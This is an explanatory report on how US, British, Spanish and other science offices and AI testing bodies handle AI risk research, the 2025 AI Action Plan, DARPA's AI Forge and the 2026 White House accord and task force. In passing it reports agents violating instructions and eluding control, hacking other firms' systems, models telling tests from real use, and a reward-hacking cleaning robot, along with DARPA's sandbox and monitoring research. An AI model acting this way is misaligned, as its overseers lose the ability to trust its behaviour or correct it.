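# How national science and technology offices engage with AI risk and safety research

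## What science and technology offices are and what they can do about AI

A national science and technology office is a public body whose main task is to give a government or parliament scientific advice, or to coordinate its science policy. The United States, Britain, Spain, India and China have such offices, all of which have worked on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most can bring experts together, summarise evidence and suggest research priorities. Because most cannot make or enforce rules, their effect on AI depends on whether somebody with more power acts on their advice.

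### Three kinds of office

Some offices advise the head of government directly. Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020), its director's primary function is to advise on "issues that require attention at the highest level of Government". The duties listed in the U.S. Code (2011) are advisory: making assessments and recommendations, identifying emerging areas of science, and reporting every year to the President and Congress. OSTP can also steer other agencies' work. It leads the Genesis Mission, a programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, while agencies such as NIST, the federal standards institute, run the projects.

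Britain's nearest equivalent is the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean. GO-Science describes itself in *About us* as operationally independent, although it belongs administratively to the business and science department. It convenes experts at short notice, writes rapid assessments of new technologies and helps departments think about the long term. In an emergency, it assembles the scientific group that advises the government's crisis committee.

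Most members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) hold jobs outside the federal government. The January 2025 executive order that set up the present council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), allows up to 24 members, with the President's science adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as co-chairs. Federal agencies must give the council information the co-chairs request, as far as the law permits. Members are unpaid, and the Department of Energy provides funds and staff support. The council lapses after two years unless the President extends it. Outside members bring knowledge that a small White House staff lacks, but the President they advise also appoints them.

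Parliamentary technology assessment offices serve legislators rather than ministers. In Spain, Oficina C works for the Congress of Deputies, the lower house. Its staff read peer-reviewed research, interview scientists and use a standard procedure, the Method C, to condense their findings into reports available to all deputies and the public. Oficina C's *Activities* also lists closed-door meetings for parliamentary staff and a scheme that pairs deputies with scientists. By 2024 the office had published 17 reports, with contributions from more than 400 scientists, and had invited the public to propose topics. It operates under an agreement between Congress and FECYT, a public science foundation. *Anuncio de la Fundación Española para la Ciencia y la Tecnología* (2026), a notice in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, announced the agreement's extension.

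### Regulators, research funders and AI safety institutes

A regulator can compel companies to follow rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an example the Associated Press uses in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), crash-tests cars with dummies inside them, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Neither OSTP nor GO-Science has comparable powers over AI companies. Research funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, decide which projects receive their grants, whereas a science office can usually only recommend where such money should go.

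AI safety institutes are easier to confuse with science offices, because they too inform governments and seldom give orders. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to DSIT, the science department that the British government broke up in July 2026, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists three ways its work takes effect: the institute shares findings with policymakers, helps turn them into standards and protocols, and advises the developers whose models it tests. The list does not include refusing licences or ordering recalls. AISI differs from GO-Science in that it employs specialists to run experiments on the models themselves, while GO-Science mostly assembles what others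 have found.

In 2025 the Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AP also reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

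In both countries these institutes have moved closer to the centre of government. Britain transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, as the UK government announced in *Machinery of Government changes*. In the United States, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited the director of OSTP and the National Cyber Director to manage CAISSI jointly, and that three of its senior officials would report to them. The report relies on unnamed officials, though two former officials separately told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could soften unwelcome test results. Others expect the arrangement to bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. A science office that manages a testing body can do more than advise, but it is less independent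 of the results.

### The risks, and the evidence that governments share

Many governments now work from a common description of AI risk, the *International AI Safety Report*. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present called for a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work on the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and more than 100 experts gave guidance. External specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees.

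Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each chose a member of the panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The 29 include Britain, Spain, India and China, but not the United States. Some nominees come from science offices. Canada's member, for example, is its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, according to the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Panel members agree to promote the findings in their own countries, but they give only technical feedback on the text, and the report contains no policy recommendations. These limits probably make it easier for China and Britain to nominate members to the same panel, but they also leave national offices to work out what the findings mean for their own country. A modest example is the Australian government's web page *International AI safety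 report 2026* (2025), which summarises the findings and names the Australian contributors.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. A slightly finer division is useful for the work of science offices. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in fraud, hacking or making weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Accidents are unintended harms. AI systems fabricate information and write faulty code, and the danger grows with AI agents because they carry out long tasks with little supervision, which gives people fewer chances to step in. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

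Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The evidence on this risk has moved so quickly that an adviser who relied only on the February 2026 assessment by Bengio and colleagues would have been out of date within months. In that assessment, which used material published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. By July, a UN panel of 40 scientists, co-chaired by Bengio, was warning that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating, according to *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (dpa-AFX). The Associated Press describes reports by September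 of systems eluding their makers' control.

Economists disagree about job losses. Some expect new work to replace the old, and others think widespread automation could push down both employment and wages. The early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* shows no effect on total employment, but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The remaining risk, damage to public information, involves science offices in a second way, because people also make false claims about AI itself.

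Some of the expertise on the most severe of these risks is outside government, in long-term safety organisations. These are non-profit or academic bodies that study severe or catastrophic risks, including those from future AI systems. Someone from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Australian group Good Ancestors Policy was among the reviewers. Such organisations can employ specialists on questions that nobody in a small advisory office covers. However, they have no official authority, and an office taking their advice has to bear in mind that they exist because their founders and donors already believe the risks are serious.

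### Misinformation made with AI, and misleading claims about AI

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. For example, a person who fabricates a video and posts it to mislead voters is spreading disinformation, while someone who believes the video and shares it in good faith is spreading misinformation.

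AI makes such material cheaper to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. They found that real-world manipulation was documented but not yet widespread, and that labelling content as AI-generated had not proved effective at reducing it. Science offices can assess such evidence, but other bodies usually hold the powers to act on it. In Britain, the culture department took over responsibility for online safety and for mis- and disinformation in the reorganisation of July 2026.

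Misleading claims about AI risk, whether made by people or generated by AI, are a separate problem. They can exaggerate a danger or dismiss a real one, and it is often hard to tell whether a claim is false. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a paper describing a hypothetical 2028 in which AI had destroyed large numbers of jobs. The Nasdaq share index fell by more than 1 per cent on the Monday after the paper's release and recovered the next day. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the paper "science fiction" and said that it broke basic rules of economic accounting, as Niquette and Shirley (2026) report in *White House economist dismisses Citrini AI risk report as 'science fiction'*.

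Yared may be right about the accounting, but the paper described a possible future. One can test a scenario's assumptions but cannot refute it like a forged photograph. At the same event, Yared said that the administration's position on AI was "to lean into it". An official who both promotes a technology and rules on claims about its dangers will persuade fewer sceptics than a body that sets out its evidence and uncertainties. Science offices are better placed to explain evidence and uncertainties than to police content, provided the public regards them as independent.

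### One question, from request to decision

An official who wants to know whether AI makes cyberattacks easier can commission a report from a science advisory council. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed at its first meeting to commission a PCAST report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). The 2025 order lets the President and the co-chairs put questions to the council, and how they frame those questions shapes the answers. Framing can be disputed. When OSTP asked the public in 2025 which regulations might hinder the adoption of AI, Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025) objected in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* that this was "precisely the wrong question".

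The question then needs to specify the attacker, because "easier" could mean easier for a state intelligence service or for a teenager with no training. AISI first works with security agencies to identify which attacks could do serious harm and what an AI model would need to be able to do to assist them. It has built more than 80 automated tests of those abilities. Quick tests tend to miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so specialists in hacking and in AI also probe the models by hand. To measure how much AI helps untrained attackers, AISI plans to compare two groups of less skilled people attempting cyber tasks, one with AI models and the other with only the internet.

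A science office collects the results of such experiments but rarely runs them itself. The results seldom all support the same conclusion. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI system working on its own found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3 per cent of a high-school-level contest but then solved none of the challenges in a professional one. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI already helps attackers, but that nobody could yet show whether it had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. They knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people.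 During 2026, according to the Associated Press, AI companies disclosed that their own models had been involved in troubling cyberattacks, so PCAST has newer evidence to weigh.

Expert review comes next, and its form depends on the office. PCAST can set up technical groups, and its co-chairs can request security clearances for members who need to see classified material. GO-Science can call a roundtable. Reviewers look for errors and overstatement, and in this case they would have to ask how far contest results apply to real networks, where attackers often cannot see the source code.

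The offices differ most in what they publish. Oficina C gives its reports to both deputies and the public. AISI withholds some of its methods and aims because they are sensitive, which is reasonable when a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work and makes it easier for officials to ignore findings they dislike.

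The office's influence ends once the official has its report. Evidence can show that a model helps attackers, but it cannot settle how much safeguards should hamper defenders, who use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, or how long to wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this question of timing the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed. According to the White House, the task force that commissioned the PCAST report did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting and instead planned a system for AI laboratories to warn the government of breaches. If the council finds that AI makes attacks easier, the President and Congress will decide whether a warning system is enough.

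## The United States: the White House science office and AI safety research

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out a detailed view of AI risk in 2016 and has since coordinated research plans and a national action plan that deal with AI safety. Other agencies do most of the work on AI safety. DARPA, a military research agency, runs a new programme on understanding and controlling advanced AI, and the Commerce Department has a small centre that tests new models. OSTP's influence depends on what these agencies do with its priorities and how much money they have.

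### The 2016 report on superintelligent AI

In 2016 OSTP held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 replies to a request for public comment. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, co-chaired by an OSTP official, then wrote *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which OSTP's director manages, coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The subcommittee's members came from bodies as different as the Department of Education and the Central Intelligence Agency.

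The council separated narrow AI, which handles a particular kind of task such as translation, from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person at every kind of mental work. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

One reason was that the council expected general AI to be at least decades away and believed that private-sector experts agreed. In a covering letter, John Holdren, then OSTP's director, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Researchers had tried for decades to broaden narrow systems into general ones and had made little progress. They had also been too optimistic before. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40 years.

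The council also considered a scenario in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one still, until machine intelligence rises suddenly beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The council thought this far from certain and perhaps impossible. It thought machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually, even after passing the human level.

The council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term even if the fears turned out to be justified. It reasoned that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to deal with worse ones later, and that the government could meanwhile invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

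This position was cautious but not dismissive, and some of the people most worried about superintelligence welcomed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies long-term risks from AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), mainly because the council had recommended research on longer-term capabilities. President Obama took a similar position in a magazine interview that year. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show that general intelligence was approaching.

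The council gave more space to practical safety problems. At the workshops, AI experts told officials that concern about safety was one of the main factors keeping AI out of real-world use. The council illustrated these problems with a cleaning robot from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. If the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it could disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. While trying out new ways of mopping, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Its owners cannot check every object it throws away, so it has to learn from limited feedback that it may discard a sweet wrapper but should set aside a mobile phone. Each of these failures comes from an instruction that leaves out something people take for granted, and can happen without superintelligence.

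Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended extensive testing, in which developers make a long list of possible bad outcomes and create specialised tests to rule them out. Such a list omits failures nobody has thought of. The council also wanted AI developers to learn from the builders of aircraft and power plants, who have long experience of assembling evidence that a system is safe.

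### How the 2016 judgement has held up

The 20 years in the covering letter run until 2036, so it is too early to say whether Holdren and Smith were right. But the council's own evidence gave little support to a confident date. The council cited a review which found that technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more.

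The gap between narrow and general AI has shrunk. OSTP had asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was getting closer. The technical challenge they mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single commercial language model now does all of this. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, describes scientific models that are beginning to surpass human experts, which makes the models' results very hard to check.

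The claim that policy should be much the same whether the danger is a faulty product or a loss of control has held up in part. Research into why AI systems behave as they do is worth funding in either case, but expensive precautions are harder to justify without knowing how serious the danger is. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Amodei, who had presented the cleaning-robot paper's ideas at OSTP's workshop ten years earlier and now runs Anthropic, called for developers to pace their work on new models. A slower pace is justified only if the risk of losing control is serious, so a government has to judge that risk before it can choose a policy. President Trump blames "negative forces" for such concerns and has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces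 formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The council correctly warned that competition could make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to monitor. It therefore recommended that its AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones, and that industry tell the government when new ones were likely. But the council could only ask companies to do this, and the government still depends heavily on what they choose to disclose.

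### Research plans and the 2023 executive order

Alongside its 2016 report, the council published a National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research. Agencies had invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research and development in 2015. The council wanted this spending to increase steadily, with an emphasis on basic and long-term research. Companies tend to neglect such research because they pay its full cost but share the benefit with everyone else.

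The National Science and Technology Council updated the plan in 2019 and again in 2023, with the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). At the time of the 2023 update, Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), chaired both the council and its committee on AI. The committee's rotating co-chairs included the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department official responsible for standards. OSTP does not award the grants, but this arrangement gives the people who do a part in choosing the priorities, and so a reason to follow them.

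Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act, which made OSTP responsible for coordinating federal AI research and directed NSF to fund it (House Science Committee, 2026). The act also led to a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which NSF launched in 2024 to give researchers computing power and data for their own experiments. This matters for safety research because few universities can afford to train or study the largest models. Without such help, most of the people able to examine these models would work for the companies that sell them.

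President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to more direct work on safety, much of it at NIST. The results listed by NIST (2025) include a draft guide to managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general-purpose models that people could use for harm. In November 2024 NIST completed a report on reducing the risks of synthetic content, such as fabricated images. It also released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Another NIST programme, ARIA, tests the risks and effects of AI in conditions closer to everyday use, because a model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave differently when many people use it for purposes its developers did not expect.

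Trump revoked the order in 2025. His administration argued that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", although the NIST products just described are voluntary guidance and software. NIST kept working on testing, and the next national plan assigned it more work.

### Safety research in the AI Action Plan

OSTP coordinated that plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The summary in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a race for "global dominance" in AI and groups the government's tasks under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the provisions on safety research come under innovation. The full text, which AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), explains that they are there because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are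 at stake. Developers often cannot say why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

The administration chose three research topics in response. Interpretability is the study of how to make AI systems' behaviour and decisions understandable to people. AI control covers techniques that make systems reliably carry out human intentions and let people correct them. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to deceive or disrupt it. The plan also covers evaluation, which means testing what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it. The table lists the main tasks. CAISI was then the name of the federal testing centre.

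| Task in the 2025 plan | Agencies responsible |
|---|---|
| Start a development programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF |
| Write a new national AI research plan that gives priority to the same topics | OSTP |
| Organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws | Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, with CAISI, NSF and universities |
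| Publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes | NIST, including CAISI |
| Support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | NIST, Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies |
| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year for agencies and researchers | CAISI |
| Build places to test AI systems securely in real-world settings | Department of Energy and NSF |
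| Bring together the NIST AI Consortium to develop measurement methods | Department of Commerce |
| Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions | CAISI |

OSTP is responsible for the research plan in this list. Elsewhere the administration asked it to identify federal regulations that hinder AI and to help collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. OSTP therefore both coordinates safety research and works to remove obstacles to the technology. These tasks can be compatible, since hospitals and armies are more likely to adopt systems they can trust, but they conflict when a test shows that a profitable system is not ready.

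Specialists in AI risk mostly approved of the research provisions. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought each of the three proposals on interpretability and control would probably help secure frontier AI, and supported the work on evaluation because the science is still at an early stage. Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to include neglected subjects, such as what happens when many AI systems interact. He thought public money should go to research that companies have little reason to fund.

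### What the agencies have done since

The clearest result so far is AI Forge, the DARPA programme called for in the plan. At a DARPA workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA and NSF announced the programme on 1 June, with CAISI as a partner. Universities will lead the projects and get access to computing power and models like those that frontier companies use.

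Some of the problems are about finding causes. Many existing interpretability methods show only that an input feature was associated with a decision, not that it caused the decision. DARPA wants methods that identify the internal mechanism responsible and predict how it will behave under stress, so that an operator can test the explanation. It also wants investigators to be able to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, even when they cannot see inside the model. This would require continuous monitoring and a trustworthy record of what the system did. AI could write the explanations, but DARPA warns that they might be fluent and wrong, and so encourage people to trust a system too much.

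In its work on control, DARPA assumes that an AI agent may not be trustworthy. One of its research problems concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do and what information it can reach. Checking every action in advance would make the agent too slow, so DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval, while other checks run afterwards or on a sample. This would depend on identifying the high-stakes actions correctly, and a series of steps that each look harmless can still do damage. Another project would monitor the agent as it works and intervene when it departs from its instructions, for example by removing one of its tools. DARPA also wants models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person for guidance.

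Testing is also difficult because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. DARPA therefore wants evaluations that change conditions during the test and better predict what an agent will do in use. In its 2016 report, the council had treated loss of control as a distant and speculative problem, whereas DARPA asks engineers to contain the "rogue behavior" of automated scientists.

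DARPA selects the programme's problems for their military and intelligence value, because it believes companies will not pay for research without an early commercial return. But companies helped draw up the list of problems, which may make it less likely to include the subjects that O'Brien feared they would neglect. On the programme's web page, also titled *AI Forge*, DARPA says it expects shared early research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Research on control can make AI safer, but it can also encourage people to use AI in more dangerous places, so the overall effect on risk is uncertain.

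It is also too early to judge the results. The June guide was a call for proposals, which NSF announced together with a request for information from researchers. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, but it appeared on a commercial grants blog, and the figures need confirmation from the agencies. A later programme page from GovSignals adds a fourth topic, AI assurance, to the original three, so the programme has continued to develop.

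The agencies' work on evaluation has mostly produced guidance. CAISI agreed to provide testing tools and advice to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. According to GSA, the two will test advanced models in real government work and write checklists for other agencies. CAISI also published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare language models. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes related work on statistical models that estimate the uncertainty in a test score more precisely, which is useful because a small difference between two scores may be due to chance or to the choice of questions. FedScoop reported that NIST has also revived its AI consortium. This work helps buyers compare products, but it does not establish whether anyone should release a dangerous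 model.

The administration gives computing and scientific discovery much more publicity than AI safety. At a White House science summit on 8 October 2026, it announced a regional computing consortium in the Southeast, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026). The home page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* mentions "frontier security" as a subject of executive action in 2026, but the three orders it features are about using AI in science, granting permits for data centres and exporting American technology.

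In 2016 the council used "super intelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people. In September 2026 Trump adopted the term as a new name for AI in general, which is what it means in these titles. NIST retitled its main AI page, first published in 2017, as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), and the page still covers ordinary work on testing and standards. Official documents are now harder to interpret, since a programme on "super intelligence" may have nothing to do with the risks the term used to suggest.

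### The federal testing centre

The AI Safety Institute began under Biden as a new division of the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the government's guidelines on tests and transparency. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as CAISSI, but kept its testing role and, through the action plan, added work on procurement, Chinese models and research policy.

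The centre's budget of $10 million a year is small for so many tasks. It is about an eighth of what the British institute receives, and less than 1 per cent of what the US government was already spending on unclassified AI research in 2015. Testing a frontier model takes specialists whom the companies also want to hire, and each new model may require new tests. OpenAI, whose models the centre would examine, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company may have its own reasons, since a favourable government test could reassure customers, but its request suggests that the industry's critics are not the only ones worried about underfunding.

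The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. Other staff have left. An acting director who also runs a much larger institute has less time to defend the centre's budget or argue with a company about access to a model.

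By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Without the reports, the public cannot tell whether a company has fixed a fault and must rely mainly on the companies' own accounts of their models.

The two former officials who told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line to the White House spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the story does not name the White House office involved. CNA is more specific, reporting that OSTP's director was invited to help manage the centre. Neither report makes clear how much control OSTP would have, or whether White House staff could change a test result or prevent its publication.

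The critics fear political interference in findings on subjects as serious as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be able to shape policy. Her concern is especially serious because the administration wants the United States to win an AI race, and an unfavourable report on a leading American model could look like a setback.

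On the other hand, a small office inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. Officials who report to the White House might get more money and be heard before a decision rather than after it. Britain's institute has also moved closer to the centre of government, but the British government announced the move publicly. An informal reporting line is harder for legislators to oversee because they may not know who gave an instruction or who should answer for it.

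The halt in publication seems to have begun before the new arrangement, so it does not show that the arrangement has already led to censorship. Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press described the request to report to the White House as recent in November. Departures and the lack of a permanent director could also explain the halt, as could an instruction from above, which the administration has done little to rule out. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead referred to the Super Intelligence Force and the report that Trump had commissioned from PCAST. The Hindustan Times list of the task force's leaders does not include the director of OSTP.

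Funding could increase without closer political control. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger laboratory to work alongside the testing centre. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs under a government contract. The federation argues that this would give the Commerce Department more flexibility and make it easier to recruit specialists. An outside operator might also give researchers some distance from political staff, although the department would still control the contract.

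## The United States: the science advisers' report on AI risk

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, decided on 15 October 2026 to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, the President's council of science advisers. The request lets the council directly advise officials who are about to recommend a policy. But 12 of the 13 members whom the White House named in March come from business, and several lead companies that build AI models or sell the equipment to run them. The report's value will depend on what evidence the council can get and how it handles its members' interests.

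### The White House Accord

The first step was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

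Each company is to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The companies promised to focus particularly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure their models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

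Investors similarly rely on auditors to check company accounts. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited that agency's methods as a model for AI. Financial auditors work to published accounting standards. The accord, by contrast, sets no single testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves. Until those standards exist, one auditor could approve safeguards that another would reject.

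The accord creates no new legal duties, and the auditors report to the company's board. But Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, has said the government will not simply wait for companies to declare that they have done their work. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, he suggested that officials should be able to verify compliance and take enforcement action, which they would have to do under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them. The signatories also accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

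### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadline

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The outside participants are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs PCAST, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

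These officials have already taken positions on AI risk. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risk. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, another member, has called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. But Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the Force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

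Under its charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Without a legal duty to notify, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

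The Force has 120 days to finish its work. The period began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It ends on 12 February 2027, but the charter allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a government agency. By then the Force is supposed to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI's risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation.

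That deadline applies to the Force's own report. NDTV, relaying the White House account of the meeting, gives no date for PCAST's report, but the council would have to finish some weeks earlier for its findings to influence the Force. The council will lapse in January 2027, before the Force's deadline, unless the President extends it.

The PCAST report is unfinished but already politically useful. The White House cited it in reply to questions about CAISSI, the federal testing centre. A study in progress lets officials show that they take a risk seriously while postponing a decision about it.

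### What the council has to assess

The commission covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. PCAST may also look at other concerns. The Department of Labor will handle effects on workers, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

In each area, PCAST can answer some questions from published research, but others depend on secret or commercial information. It has a right to information from federal agencies, but not from companies.

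The Force plans to examine six kinds of critical infrastructure, the systems that a country cannot easily do without: financial services, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. PCAST can use published tests to judge how well current models find and exploit weaknesses in software. It can also study public warnings about flaws in industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and switch circuits. Many controllers are old, and operators cannot easily shut them down for an update. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, these controllers could stay exposed for months.

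PCAST cannot learn from public sources which waterworks or power stations still have these flaws, because operators have good reason to keep that private. Intelligence agencies have the best evidence on whether foreign governments already use AI to break into American networks, and AI companies have records of customers who tried to misuse their models. Without their information, PCAST could describe what an attacker might do and recommend general defences, but it could not say which repairs are most urgent.

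In biology, a dual-use model that helps a scientist develop a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. PCAST can use published studies to compare models with specialists on questions about laboratory work. Trials with beginners, like those AISI plans for cyberattacks, can measure how much practical help a model gives. The council could also examine whether companies that make DNA to order screen both their customers and the orders. This screening may be as important as a model's refusal to answer, since an attacker needs materials as well as advice.

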